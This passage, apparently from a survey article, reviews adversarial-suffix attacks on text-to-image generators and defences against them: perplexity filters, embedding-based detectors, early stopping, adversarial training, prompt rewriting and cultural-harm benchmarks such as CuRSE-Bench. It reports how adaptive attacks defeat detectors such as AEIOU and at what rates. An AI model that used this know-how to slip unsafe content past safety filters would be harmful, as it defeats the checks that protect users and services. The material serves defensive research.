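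Few of the attacks adapt to the defence, which is the most serious gap in these tests. Many tests reuse prompts optimised against an unprotected model, so a low success rate shows only that the defence stops those particular prompts. An adaptive attack searches for new prompts against the protected model, and may find some that work where the old ones failed. Such a test needn't involve barred content, since a developer could erase the concept of swans from a model and then search for a suffix that makes it produce them again.

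Yousaf and colleagues report one test that they call adaptive. Its 310 prompts succeeded 84.5 to 95.5 percent of the time on the unprotected model, depending on the judge, and 1.3 to 2.3 percent with SAGE. The search looked for text whose CLIP embedding matched that of an unsafe phrase, but they don't specify whether it used the original encoder or the one that SAGE had altered. If it used the original, the prompts were not adapted to SAGE. It is also unclear whether the four attacks on SPOT were fully adapted to it, because Lee and colleagues do not report a search that took both the rewriter and the image check into account.

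## 2024 to 2026: detecting suffixes and repairing models

The simplest defence against a nonsense suffix is to flag text that looks like nonsense. A filter can do this without predicting what image the suffix would produce.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter runs the prompt through a language model, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the perplexity is

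PPL = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 10, as if the model had chosen each token from ten equally likely ones. If a search program adds two tokens with a probability of 0.00001 each, the perplexity rises to about 215, and a filter with a threshold of 100 blocks the prompt. If the prompt had 40 tokens with a probability of 0.1 instead of four, the same suffix would raise the perplexity only to 15.5, so the filter should also score short stretches of text separately.

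The filter needs no examples of attacks and no access to the generator. But it measures only how unusual the wording is, so it would also block a harmless suffix, such as one that turns a horse into a swan. Many harmless prompts are unusual too, because people often write them as lists of subjects, artists and styles, and use invented names, foreign words and misspellings. A stricter threshold blocks more suffixes but also more of these prompts.

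The perplexity filter also gives little protection against a suffix that reads like ordinary English, which a language model can write. In *DiSCO*, Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026) tested such suffixes on 931 prompts from a collection of users' requests for sexual content. The share of prompts that produced nudity rose from 24.5 to 38.5 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 12.6 to 23.5 percent on FLUX and from 6.3 to 10.4 percent on Stable Diffusion 3. They did not run a perplexity filter on these suffixes. In 2025, Google's Gemini team described both false alarms and fluent attacks as limits of the filter for language models.

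### Detectors that use the embeddings

A suffix can change the picture only by changing the prompt's embeddings, so a detector can check them for banned content whether the wording is strange or fluent.

Latent Guard, a detector from 2024, compares the prompt with a list of banned concepts. The text encoder produces embeddings for the prompt and for each concept, and a small trained network maps these into a new space, where a prompt should lie close to the concepts it expresses. The detector blocks the prompt if its distance to any listed concept is below a threshold. If "swan" were on the list, a prompt that asks for a horse but ends in a swan suffix should lie close to it. A developer can add a concept without retraining the network, but the method offers little protection against unlisted concepts.

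GuardT2I, also from 2024, uses a language model trained to translate the prompt's embeddings back into a plain sentence. The detector checks that sentence for banned words and compares it with the original prompt. The horse prompt with its suffix might come back as "a swan swimming in a lake", and the mismatch would reveal the hidden subject. A moderator can also read the translation to see why the detector refused a request. The drawback is that the language model has to run for every prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured about 0.35 seconds per prompt for GuardT2I and 0.17 seconds for Latent Guard in *AEIOU*, a paper on another detector.

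*SafeGuider* uses only the embedding of the end-of-text marker, where CLIP gathers information from the whole prompt. The encoder processes the prompt as usual, then a small neural network converts the embedding's 768 numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1, and the system treats a score of 0.5 or less as unsafe. The developers used 9,275 ordinary captions, 8,585 prompts that mostly express unsafe content indirectly, and 2,000 optimised prompts from a collection called MMA. They kept about a fifth of these for testing and trained the network on the rest.

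The classifier wrongly flagged 0.70 percent of the captions that were not in its training data and 0.15 percent of 2,000 captions from COCO. It missed 1.1 percent of the remaining MMA prompts and less than 0.5 percent of the sexual prompts in two other optimised collections. A version retrained for T5's embeddings had similar results on FLUX. The classifier missed more of the indirectly worded requests, about 5 or 6 percent depending on the generator.

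The classifier may have learned to recognise optimised text as well as unsafe content, because every optimised prompt in its training data was unsafe and the harmless examples were ordinary captions. The embeddings make this plausible. On a statistical measure of the distance between groups, where zero means no difference, the optimised prompts were 0.993 from the captions and the indirectly worded ones were 0.496. An entity-swap suffix would be a useful test, because if the classifier flagged a prompt for a harmless swan, it would be reacting to the style of the text.

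### Stopping generation early

The detector by Li and colleagues, called CSTI, works after generation has begun. It uses the two sets of activations that classifier-free guidance already computes, one with the prompt and one without it. In their tests, each generator took 50 steps to make an image, and the detector worked as follows:

1. At steps 5, 10 and 15, it subtracts the activations without the prompt from those with the prompt, in one layer of the network. The result, D = Hᵖ − H∅, represents the prompt's effect on that layer.
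2. For each channel of D, it computes the mean and the root mean square over all positions in the image.
3. It compresses these statistics into 128 numbers, and a linear classifier turns them into a risk score.
4. It compares the score with the scores of 200 harmless prompts. If no more than 14 of those are at least as high, it stops the generation.

The two statistics capture different effects. If the prompt changes a channel by +1 in half of the image and by −1 in the other half, the mean is 0 but the root mean square is 1. The detector caught 85.9 percent of unsafe prompts with the mean alone, 82.6 percent with the root mean square alone, and 94.5 percent with both.

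Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each generator and each kind of content, using 144 examples of the content and 256 harmless prompts. Because they used no attack prompts, the classifiers could not learn what optimised text looks like. Their success on such text is therefore better evidence that the prompt's unsafe meaning can be detected inside the generator.

The limit of 14 in 200 is meant to keep the false-positive rate below 7.5 percent. This guarantee holds only if future harmless prompts resemble the 200 used to set the limit. With all three steps, the average rate on other harmless prompts was 4.2 percent. But versions with only one step had rates of 10.4 to 15.9 percent, which suggests that the two sets of harmless prompts differed. A service would need to check the limit against its own users' requests.

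Stopping at step 15 saved 61 to 72 percent of the time needed to make an image and left accepted images unchanged. The method needs a generator that computes both versions at each step, which some fast generators don't do because they run without guidance. Stopping early would also save less computation with a generator that takes only four steps.

### Detection at the same false-positive rate

In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared CSTI with six other detectors on five generators, all at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The table shows the percentage of MMA prompts that five of the detectors caught. IGD examines the noise the generator predicts, and Wukong uses early features inside the denoising network.

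| Generator | Latent Guard | GuardT2I | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 84.7 | 95.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 56.3 | 55.4 | 87.9 | 77.9 | 90.3 |
| SDXL | 64.9 | 60.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 92.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 66.3 | 62.4 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 78.4 |
| Z-Image | 60.5 | 55.8 | 36.9 | 96.3 | 92.9 |

CSTI had the highest rate in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it led IGD by less than two percentage points on the MMA prompts, so the advantage there comes mostly from examining the generation process and may have little to do with CSTI's particular design. The larger differences on newer generators are better evidence for CSTI itself. CSTI's developers ran these tests, which cover only nudity and violence and leave out *SafeGuider* and *AEIOU*.

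The lower rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 may not mean that more unsafe images get through. Li and colleagues count a prompt as unsafe even if the generator would have produced a harmless image. When Zhang and colleagues ran the MMA prompts without protection, 76.7 percent produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 5.4 percent did on Stable Diffusion 3, a close relative of version 3.5. If most of the prompts no longer work, their unsafe meaning may also have less effect on the activations that CSTI measures. Counting the unsafe images that escaped detection would show whether more get through.

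The results for the older detectors depend heavily on the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that GuardT2I caught 84 percent of the MMA prompts and wrongly flagged 7.8 percent of COCO captions, while Latent Guard caught 78 percent and wrongly flagged 14.0 percent. In the tests for *SafeGuider*, GuardT2I caught 82 percent of the MMA prompts but refused 48 percent of COCO captions and 73 percent of captions from another collection.

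Harmless prompts also differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,600 harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones:

| Detector | False positives, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | False positives, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CSTI | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| Latent Guard | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| GuardT2I | 32.5% | 26.1% |

The researchers first adapted the trainable detectors with 200 prompts from the same benchmark and used the others as released. These figures may therefore be lower than they would be for a service handling difficult requests of a kind its detector was not trained on.

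### Attackers who know the defence

Li and colleagues used existing prompts and report no test in which an attacker knew how CSTI worked.

*SafeGuider* reports such a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The simulated attacker knew everything about the generator and the classifier. An attack counted as a success only if the prompt passed the classifier and an automatic detector found nudity in the image. Without protection, 87.2 percent of the original prompts succeeded. With *SafeGuider*, the success rate was 0.46 percent for the original prompts and at most 1.84 percent for prompts adapted to the defence.

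The developers argue that the attacker's two aims, passing the classifier and producing an unsafe image, conflict because a prompt has to lose much of its unsafe meaning to pass. Their results support this. In the version of the test with the highest pass rate, 7.3 percent of prompts passed, but only 13 percent of those produced nudity.

There were very few successes. The percentages fit a set of 218 prompts. If that was the number tested, the highest rate represents four successes, and the true rate could plausibly be above 4 percent. The attacks also failed on one generator with one family of search methods.

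The tests of *AEIOU* give a reason for caution. This detector examines the attention heads, the parallel units inside each layer of the text encoder. For each head, Wang and colleagues find the direction u that best separates unsafe prompts from harmless ones. If c is the head's output for a new prompt at the end-of-text marker, the prompt's score is the average over all heads of

⟨c, u⟩ / ‖u‖

which is the length of c along that direction. A high average indicates unsafe content. With CLIP, the detector caught 99.9 percent of the existing MMA prompts and wrongly flagged 0.85 percent of harmless captions. A version trained without any adversarial prompts still caught 99.1 percent, so the high rate does not depend on having seen similar attacks.

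The detector did much worse against an attacker who knew the defence. Of 100 attempts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 28 succeeded according to human judges and 31 according to an automatic classifier, compared with 75 and 79 without protection. Most attempts still failed, but the detector's near-perfect score on existing prompts was a poor guide to its performance against this attacker.

Wang and colleagues then added 25 successful attack prompts to the training data and gave them extra weight, which reduced the attack success rate to 6 or 7 percent. When they combined the original detector with concept erasure in the generator, none of the 100 attempts succeeded, although that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent. An attacker would need a prompt that keeps its unsafe meaning for the altered generator but hides it from the detector, which may be harder than defeating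 either one alone.

The tests of *SafeGuider* and *AEIOU* used different prompts and different searches, so their success rates can't rank the two detectors.

### Adversarial training of the text encoder

Adding successful attacks to a detector's training data is a simple form of adversarial training. Developers can train the generator's text encoder in a similar way, so that the generator no longer draws a subject even when someone searches for new ways to ask for it.

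Training alternates between attack and repair. To erase swans, for example, a program first looks for a change to the prompt that makes the model draw a swan again. It then adjusts the encoder so that the changed prompt no longer has this effect, and repeats the process with the adjusted encoder. A typical objective is

min_θ [ max_δ A(θ, c + δ) + γ · R(θ) ]

Here θ is the encoder's weights, c is the embedding of a prompt for the erased subject, and δ is a limited change to that embedding. A is high when the model generates the erased subject again, R measures the damage to results for harmless prompts, and γ sets how much that damage counts. The inner maximum over δ represents the attack, and the outer minimum over θ represents the repair.

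Homoglyph unlearning also retrains the encoder, but only for a fixed list of characters. Adversarial training keeps producing new examples, but the protection still depends on how good the search is during training and how large the changes it considers are. A different kind of prompt could fall outside that range.

Once training ends, the method refuses no requests and adds no time to each image. Its main drawback is lower image quality. AdvUnlearn, which uses this kind of training, resisted attacks best in Yousaf and colleagues' comparison but followed harmless prompts less accurately. Training is also slow because every repair requires another search.

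### Changing the prompt instead of refusing it

When *SafeGuider* flags a prompt, it tries removing words, because a wrongly flagged user may prefer a slightly different picture to a refusal. It first removes each token in turn to find which ones affect the safety score most. It then searches for a combination of deletions that gives a score of at least 0.8 while keeping the new embedding reasonably close to the original.

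This made almost no difference to ordinary prompts, because the classifier flags so few of them. The average CLIP score on COCO captions stayed at 28.41. Generation took an average of 77 seconds per prompt on the developers' hardware, compared with 65 seconds without the system. The classifier added 0.04 seconds, and the search for deletions added the rest.

Changing the prompt gives less protection than refusing it. On one collection of indirectly worded sexual prompts, the classifier alone let 5.5 percent through. When the system deleted parts of the flagged prompts instead of refusing them, every prompt produced an image, and an automatic detector found 83 percent less nudity than in the original images. The developers recommend the complete system because it always returns an image, but a service that prioritizes safety could use the classifier alone.

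DiSCO, by Zhang and colleagues, adds a suffix to the prompt to make the picture safer. Its program searches for that suffix much as an attacker's program searches for one that adds an object such as a swan. DiSCO needs no access to the generator's weights or embeddings, so a service could place it in front of a closed commercial model.

The generator first makes an image from the original prompt. If a detector finds nudity, a language model proposes words to add, and the generator makes a rough image for each proposal. CLIP compares these images with examples of the same generator's safe and unsafe output, which people have labelled in advance. The score is

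J = ½ (average similarity to safe images) − ½ (average similarity to unsafe images)

In an invented example, an image with a similarity of 0.60 to the safe examples and 0.70 to the unsafe ones scores −0.05. Another, with similarities of 0.62 and 0.58, scores +0.02, so the program ranks the words that produced it higher. The program keeps the four best candidates, extends each and repeats this until the suffix has 12 tokens. It then generates the final image at full quality.

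DiSCO reduced the average share of attack prompts that produced nudity, across four collections, from 67.1 to 46.2 percent on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 40.7 to 22.1 percent on FLUX. The share fell proportionally more when the generator already had another defence. On a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with concepts erased by RECE, it fell from 12.7 to 4.0 percent.

These figures need to be compared with those of a service that refuses every flagged image. Such a service would score zero percent on this measure, because the detector that triggers DiSCO also measures the result. DiSCO's benefit is that the user gets a picture, and a service would still need to check that picture before returning it.

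The search itself also accounts for only part of the overall reduction. In a separate test with 340 prompts that had all produced nudity, 73.2 percent still did so with random suffixes, compared with 63.1 percent with DiSCO. Most of the improvement thus came from adding some text and generating another image. A 32-token suffix lowered the share to 56.5 percent but required 2.8 times as much computation.

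DiSCO did better against the fluent suffixes that a perplexity filter would probably miss. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the share of prompts that produced nudity from 38.5 to 12.9 percent, below the 24.5 percent for the same prompts without an attack. Zhang and colleagues chose this attack because it also adds fluent text. However, the attack was not adapted to DiSCO, and its suffixes were already fixed when DiSCO added its own.

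The search is slow because it makes 180 rough images for each flagged prompt. This took between 72 and 140 seconds, depending on the generator and graphics card. FLUX normally took 0.65 seconds per image, but about 123 seconds with DiSCO. Prompts that pass the initial check avoid this delay, and a service can save a successful suffix to reuse if someone enters the same prompt again.

In normal use, DiSCO also affects image quality only for flagged prompts. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues applied it to 100 harmless captions, and the CLIP score fell by an average of 4.7 percent on the unprotected generators. The original words stay in the prompt, but the added ones can still overwhelm them. In a few cases the defence itself caused an entity swap, because the suffix brought in something common in the training data, such as the Minions.

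## 2024 to 2026: cultural harm and what suffixes add to it

Most of the defences above look for nudity or violence, which a moderator can usually recognise without knowing who will see the picture. Cultural harm is harder to define, because the same picture can insult people in one country and look ordinary in another. Researchers first studied it by asking people to find or rate such pictures. More recently, they have tested whether automatic judges change their scores when given information about a region.

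### Human testers and raters

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) invited the public to find prompts that sound harmless but produce harmful images. For example, a request for a horse sleeping in ketchup might produce what looks like a dead horse in blood. A participant typed a prompt, and the website returned up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. If an image was harmful, the participant could submit it and describe the trick in the prompt, the content of the image, the type of harm and the group it targeted. The first round, from July to October 2023, collected more than 10,000 prompt-image pairs, about 1,500 of them with detailed human descriptions.

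The form listed sexual content, violence, stereotypes, and hate or harassment as types of harm. It had no category for violating a religious practice or for a scene with an offensive local meaning. Participants could describe other harms in their own words and select religion or nationality as the target, but they first had to recognise the problem. Only 88 people submitted anything. From website visits, Quaye and colleagues estimate that 57.5 percent of participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa or Oceania. Five professional raters then checked each submission. The researchers acknowledge that these raters were probably less diverse than the participants, so the raters could have rejected a valid report because they didn't know the local meaning.

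In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) used three models to generate images of 300 cultural subjects from 64 countries, including dishes, hats, bridges, festivals and famous people. Three people of the matching nationality rated each subject's images for offence and stereotype, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a lot). The raters saw examples of stereotypes but received no definition of offence. The table shows the average ratings for subjects from developed economies (the Global North) and developing ones (the Global South).

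| Generator | Offence, North | Offence, South | Stereotype, North | Stereotype, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.29 | 1.36 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| FLUX.1 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.86 | 1.82 |

The prompts only named the subject, so these figures describe the offence that generators cause when nobody intends it. The averages are low, and the difference between North and South is small in the newer models, but a low average can still include a few very offensive pictures. Subjects from Asia had the highest average for offence, 1.55, with a standard deviation of 1.00. On a scale that starts at 1, a spread that large requires some ratings of 4 or 5.

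*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) mentions two related projects from 2025. DIVE, by Rastogi and colleagues, collects safety ratings of generated images from demographically diverse people. Qiu and colleagues evaluate cultural safety in models that handle both text and images. The main purpose of *CuRSE-Bench* is to compare a judge that has information about a culture with an otherwise similar judge that has none, which neither of the other projects does.

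### How CuRSE-Bench works

The benchmark contains scenes that look ordinary to most people but have a harmful meaning in a particular place. In an invented example, people in some country might see a blue umbrella at a wedding as a wish for the couple's death. The prompt would describe a wedding guest with a blue umbrella and leave out the umbrella's meaning.

Jang and colleagues built the prompts in three stages:

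1. A language model proposed culturally meaningful objects, gestures and practices from catalogues of symbols, legal records and scholarly work. Each needed at least two independent sources and the approval of two student researchers, at least one of them a native speaker from the region. This produced 1,452 culture-specific elements.
2. A language model wrote everyday scenes around each element. The same model, with different instructions, checked that a scene kept the element, looked harmless to outsiders and fitted the intended kind of harm.
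3. Student researchers reviewed the scenes, and at least one native speaker then confirmed that each remaining one was harmful in its region.

The result was 10,709 culture-specific prompts for East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America and South America. They cover ten kinds of harm: hate, politics, religion, sexual content, mockery, privacy, violence, self-harm, fraud and disturbing content. Another 2,648 prompts serve as controls and describe harm that is obvious without local knowledge, such as someone pointing a gun at a shop clerk.

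For the main test, a program converted every prompt into a short description of the subject, objects, situation, clothing and setting. The language model Qwen3.5-27B then scored the description from 0 to 10 for how strongly it matched the specified kind of harm. It did this seven times with different instructions. In six versions, it played a cultural anthropologist and received a paragraph of general knowledge about one region. In the seventh, it was a culture-blind judge. For each prompt, the researchers calculated

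gap = score from the target region's judge − score from the culture-blind judge

On culture-specific prompts, the regional judges gave an average score of 7.74 and the culture-blind judge gave 6.92, a gap of 0.82. On the controls, the gap was −0.02, so the regional judges were not harsher in general.

Several prompts share the same element, so they aren't independent evidence. When Jang and colleagues grouped prompts with the same documented meaning, the average gap was 0.80, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.86. The gap was positive in 74 percent of the 1,410 groups.

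The gap varied with the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Gap, culture-specific prompts | Gap, controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | +0.99 | −0.24 |
| Violence | +0.98 | −0.11 |
| Sexual content | +0.90 | +0.70 |
| Mockery | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Privacy | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Disturbing content | +0.13 | −0.29 |
| Self-harm | −0.29 | −0.10 |
| Fraud | −0.35 | −0.13 |

For sexual content, the regional judges also scored the controls much higher, so most of that gap may have little to do with local meanings. Jang and colleagues included no controls for politics or religion because they considered such harms inseparable from a particular country or religion. The gap for politics was large in every region, while the gap for religion, the category closest to most cultural-respect constraints, ranged from almost zero in North America to about 1.5 in East Asia.

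Each regional judge also scored its own region's prompts higher than the other five regional judges did. For North American prompts, the average score was 7.52 from the region's own judge and 6.17 from the others. For South Asian prompts, the difference was only 0.58.

### Knowledge or instructions?

A regional judge might give higher scores because its prompt includes information about the region, or because of its instructions to look for hidden meanings. Jang and colleagues tested this on the East Asian prompts by replacing the judge's paragraph about East Asia with the one about Europe, while keeping the anthropologist identity and the other instructions the same.

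| Knowledge given to the East Asian judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| East Asia | 7.67 |
| None | 7.45 |
| Europe | 7.16 |

The difference of 0.51 is good evidence that the content of the paragraph matters, because the judge should have scored the prompts about equally with either region's knowledge if only the instructions mattered. The difference was largest for religion, at 1.09, and close to zero for privacy and disturbing content, where local knowledge should matter little.

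However, this comparison exaggerates the benefit of the right knowledge, because the wrong knowledge lowered the score. The judge may have looked for European symbols that weren't there. Compared with no knowledge, the East Asian paragraph added only 0.22. The gap for the same region was 0.95 in the main test, probably larger because the judge with no paragraph still had the other instructions in the swap test. If so, the instructions account for much of the original gap. Comparing the two tests is only approximate, since the judge with East Asian knowledge averaged 7.31 in one and 7.67 in the other.

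The wording of the instructions supports this interpretation. In the main test, the regional judges had to consider subtle, coded and culturally specific harm. The culture-blind judge had no such instruction and had to act as if it lacked specialist regional knowledge. A real safety checker built on the same model would not normally be instructed to act this way.

In a pilot with 120 culture-specific prompts, Jang and colleagues told every judge to consider coded meanings and told the regional judges not to inflate their scores. The gap was −0.10 with these instructions and 0.59 without them. They argue that the hint about coded meanings gives the culture-blind judge the method for recognising the harm. This is encouraging for a service, because adding a sentence to a checker's instructions might help it catch much of what it would otherwise miss. The pilot can't show how much of the change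 came from the culture-blind judge scoring higher and how much from the regional judges scoring lower.

Some of the knowledge paragraphs also name symbols that appear in the prompts. After the researchers removed every prompt that might benefit from this overlap, about a third of the total, the average gap fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and the gap in Europe fell from 0.55 to 0.25. The effect remains, but the exact figure of 0.82 comes from one model with one set of instructions.

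Other models gave less clear results on the East Asian prompts. With GPT-5.5, the gap was 0.58 for culture-specific prompts and 0.25 for controls. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gaps were 0.82 and 0.18. A small Qwen model showed almost no gap for either. Seven of the eight models had a clearly larger gap for the culture-specific prompts, but the regional instructions also made most of them harsher on the controls.

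### Limits of the benchmark

The scores come from a language model. Native speakers confirmed that the prompts were harmful but did not use the same scale, so there is no human score to compare with 7.74 or 6.92. Rege and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, to rate how well generated images matched their subjects. Its ratings correlated at only 0.17 to 0.27 with people's ratings of how likely they were to find the depicted object in their own country. The two questions differ, and the human raters often disagreed with each other, so a perfect correlation would not be expected, but this is still weak support for using a model in place of people from a culture.

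The main test also uses descriptions rather than pictures. A generator might leave out the important detail, or an image checker might miss it. Jang and colleagues did have some images judged in a small South Asian test based on 40 elements. The judges were again language models. Those for South Asia gave the images an average of 7.50 for offensiveness, while those for other regions gave 3.10.

All the prompts are in English, although many people would write such requests in a local language. The benchmark doesn't cover Africa, Central Asia or Oceania, except for Egypt, which is in the Middle Eastern set, so a generator could do well on it and still offend people in most African countries.

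### The argument that suffixes threaten cultural rules

The concern about adversarial suffixes combines three claims: a suffix can change the cultural content of a picture, safety filters often have no label for cultural harm, and a checker without cultural knowledge may miss the change.

Shahariar and colleagues showed directly that a suffix can change cultural content. In their study of different parts of speech, they used one to turn a Halloween costume into a Chinese costume. In the 2022 homoglyph study, a single character also changed clothing and buildings.

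But a Chinese costume is not disrespectful in itself, and neither study tested whether a suffix could make a picture demeaning. Disrespect often depends on what someone does with an object, and actions are hard to change with a suffix. Shahariar and colleagues succeeded far less often at changing verbs than nouns.

In another way, causing offence could be easier than swapping one object for another. An entity swap fails if the original object stays in the picture, but in the invented wedding example the suffix would only have to add an umbrella, and the bride and groom could stay. The published swap rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a suffix could break a cultural rule.

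The second claim, that filters lack cultural labels, has good support. Neither *InGuard* nor the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark includes any. Jang and colleagues generated an image for every culture-specific prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the model's built-in checker for sexual content passed 99.2 percent of the images. It also passed 96.9 percent of the control images, so most of this failure is unrelated to culture.

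Llama Guard 4, a broader text moderator from Meta, did better. It has no cultural labels, but it blocked 54.4 percent of the culture-specific prompts, compared with 50.5 percent of the controls. Its lowest rate in any culture-specific category was 37.1 percent, for religion. Meta designed Llama Guard for conversations, and none of these prompts had an adversarial suffix.

Adding labels would take a lot of work. CSTI, the detector that stops generation early, used 144 examples of each kind of content. At that rate, separate classifiers for all 1,452 elements in CuRSE-Bench would need about 209,000 examples, although one classifier could probably cover several related elements. A list of banned concepts is easier to extend, but umbrellas and weddings are each harmless in most pictures, so a detector would have to recognise the combination and account for where it causes offence.

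CuRSE-Bench is the main evidence for the third claim. A culture-blind judge scored culture-specific harm lower, but still gave it an average of 6.92 out of 10. Whether a service would block such an image depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 5, the culture-blind judge might catch most of the prompts, but the published averages can't show how many. The judge also had an easier task than a real checker, because the test specified which kind of harm to look for.

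Each claim therefore has some support, but from different experiments. No experiment has followed a suffix from the search to a picture that passes a checker and that people from the culture consider disrespectful.

### Why a suffix may be unnecessary

People may be able to get culturally offensive images by asking in ordinary words. Jang and colleagues ran a sample of their prompts through five image generators, each with one filter for the prompt and another for the image. On average, 96.3 percent of the culture-specific prompts passed both filters. The researchers contrast this with rates of 0.6 to 55.2 percent for attacks optimised to get past filters.

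The figures are not directly comparable. A prompt "passed" if neither filter blocked it, and the test did not require the image to be harmful or to contain the important detail. Attack success rates often include a check of the image, but the main text of CuRSE-Bench gives no details of how the range for the optimised attacks was measured. Those attacks also generally target content that the filters are supposed to detect, such as nudity, while the culture-specific prompts contain content for which the filters may have no label.

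The controls are a better comparison because they went through the same filters under the same definition. Between 83.6 and 90.7 percent of them passed, depending on the generator, and the average was about 88 percent. The filters were therefore weak even against openly harmful requests, and the cultural prompts passed only about eight percentage points more often. The percentages are consistent with samples of 180 culture-specific prompts and 140 controls, which would be small for a benchmark with more than 13,000 prompts. The five generators also share one prompt filter, so they aren't five independent tests of it.

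Even without the comparison, the results weaken the argument that suffixes are dangerous because filters lack labels for cultural harm. A filter with no label for a kind of cultural harm is unlikely to block a plain description of it, so a suffix adds little. If the developer adds a label, someone might need a suffix to get past the filter, but a missing label can no longer explain the danger.

A suffix could still matter in narrower cases where a plain request would fail. A service might block the names of sacred figures in prompts but have no image check that recognises them. Or a developer might have erased a figure from the generator, and a search program could look for another way to produce it.

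The user may also be the victim. The malicious prompt-writing tool that Struppek and colleagues warned about could add suffixes instead of homoglyphs, although most suffixes are easier to notice than a replaced letter. A user who asked for a picture of a family would then get a demeaning one. Adding plain demeaning words would work less well, because the user could read them. The suffix would also have to work on the generator's text encoder.

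### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested optimised suffixes against a cultural-respect constraint. Researchers could do so safely with an invented rule, such as a ban on blue umbrellas at weddings. They could teach the rule to a checker and then search for suffixes that make an ordinary wedding prompt produce an image with a blue umbrella. The test would not require offensive images, but it would keep an important feature of cultural harm, that each part of the picture is harmless on its own.

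The experiment would need to include plain requests for the umbrella, to test whether the suffix was necessary, and random suffixes, to measure how often extra text changes the picture by chance. It would also need examples of ordinary weddings and ordinary umbrellas to measure false alarms. Researchers could also give the rule to the checker but not to the prompt filter, and then do the reverse, to find out which defence a suffix defeats.

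Everyone in the experiment accepts the same answer for an invented rule, which is often not true of real cultural rules. This test could therefore measure whether a suffix gets past a constraint, but not whether the constraint is fair.

### Who decides what is disrespectful

In CuRSE-Bench, 26 unpaid volunteers from 12 countries reviewed prompts as native speakers. Four came from China, three from the United States, one from India and none from Japan, although the East Asian set includes Japanese material. Only one native speaker had to confirm a prompt, so one person's opinion could decide whether it counted as harmful. The student researchers agreed fairly well on the underlying elements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). There is no such figure for the volunteers' decisions about the finished prompts.

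Each region also covers many cultures. About 71 percent of the East Asian prompts come from one part of the region, mainly China. The Middle East set includes Pakistan because Jang and colleagues grouped it by religion rather than geography. Within that set, the gap was 1.08 for prompts about the wider Islamic world but only 0.30 for prompts about particular countries. Jang and colleagues describe the regions as practical groupings and do not claim that everyone in a region shares one interpretation.

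People from the same country can also disagree about a picture. Rege and colleagues showed workers a generated image of Kaapse Klopse, a carnival in Cape Town. One South African rated it 1 out of 5 for how well it represented the culture because the person in it was of the wrong race, and another rated it 5 and called it accurate. Some disagreements came from different uses of the scale. Two Norwegians noticed that a picture meant to show a traditional costume showed only a landscape, but one rated it 1 and the other 5. Averaging the ratings would hide both the real disagreement and the confusion about the scale.

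A service also has to decide where a rule applies. It could block a picture everywhere if it offends people in one region, but this would impose each region's restrictions on everyone else. It could instead apply different rules in different countries, and CuRSE-Bench could help because it records the regions where each element is unremarkable. But people share pictures across borders, and many communities live outside the region that a judge associates with them.

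A judge for the wrong region can also do slightly worse than a culture-blind one. Judges for the three Asian and Middle Eastern regions gave European and North American prompts an average of 6.71, compared with 6.91 from the culture-blind judge. Together with the knowledge swap, this suggests that a service should not give a checker knowledge of one region and use it everywhere.

### The risk to legitimate images

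A rule against disrespect can suppress satire, religious art, journalism and criticism from within a community. Jang and colleagues tried to keep such material out of their benchmark by removing disputed symbols, reclaimed language, political dissent and satire of leaders. They used lists of terms censored by governments to find possible elements, but did not treat something as harmful just because a government had blocked it. Their criterion was whether an item denied an atrocity, provoked people or incited hostility towards a group.

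The researchers acknowledge that this line is hardest to draw for politics and religion. For example, some prompts about South American folk saints appear under crime-related harms. The sources for these prompts are mostly news reports and legal documents, but the saints have many law-abiding followers. The researchers call the classification provisional and plan to consult work in religious studies. A filter trained on the current labels could learn to treat ordinary devotion as a sign of crime.

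Safety filters already block harmless cultural requests. Rege and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for images of well-known artworks, and its filters allowed only 78.5 percent of them. The filters allowed 97.6 percent for food and fashion but 33.5 percent for named public figures, although a company may have other reasons to refuse pictures of real people. Stable Diffusion 1.5 refused much less, but it allowed art least often, at 95.2 percent. The art category includes statues, frescoes and oil paintings, so nudity may explain some of these refusals.

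CuRSE-Bench can't measure how often a judge wrongly flags harmless cultural content, because both its culture-specific prompts and its controls are harmful. It has no matching set of harmless religious ceremonies, political portraits or local jokes. A regional judge that gave high scores to everything with a strong cultural theme could therefore do well on the main test despite being a bad filter.

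False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 would produce a disrespectful picture, and a checker catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 disrespectful pictures and 49,950 legitimate ones. The legitimate ones might include many by people from the culture the rule is meant to protect.

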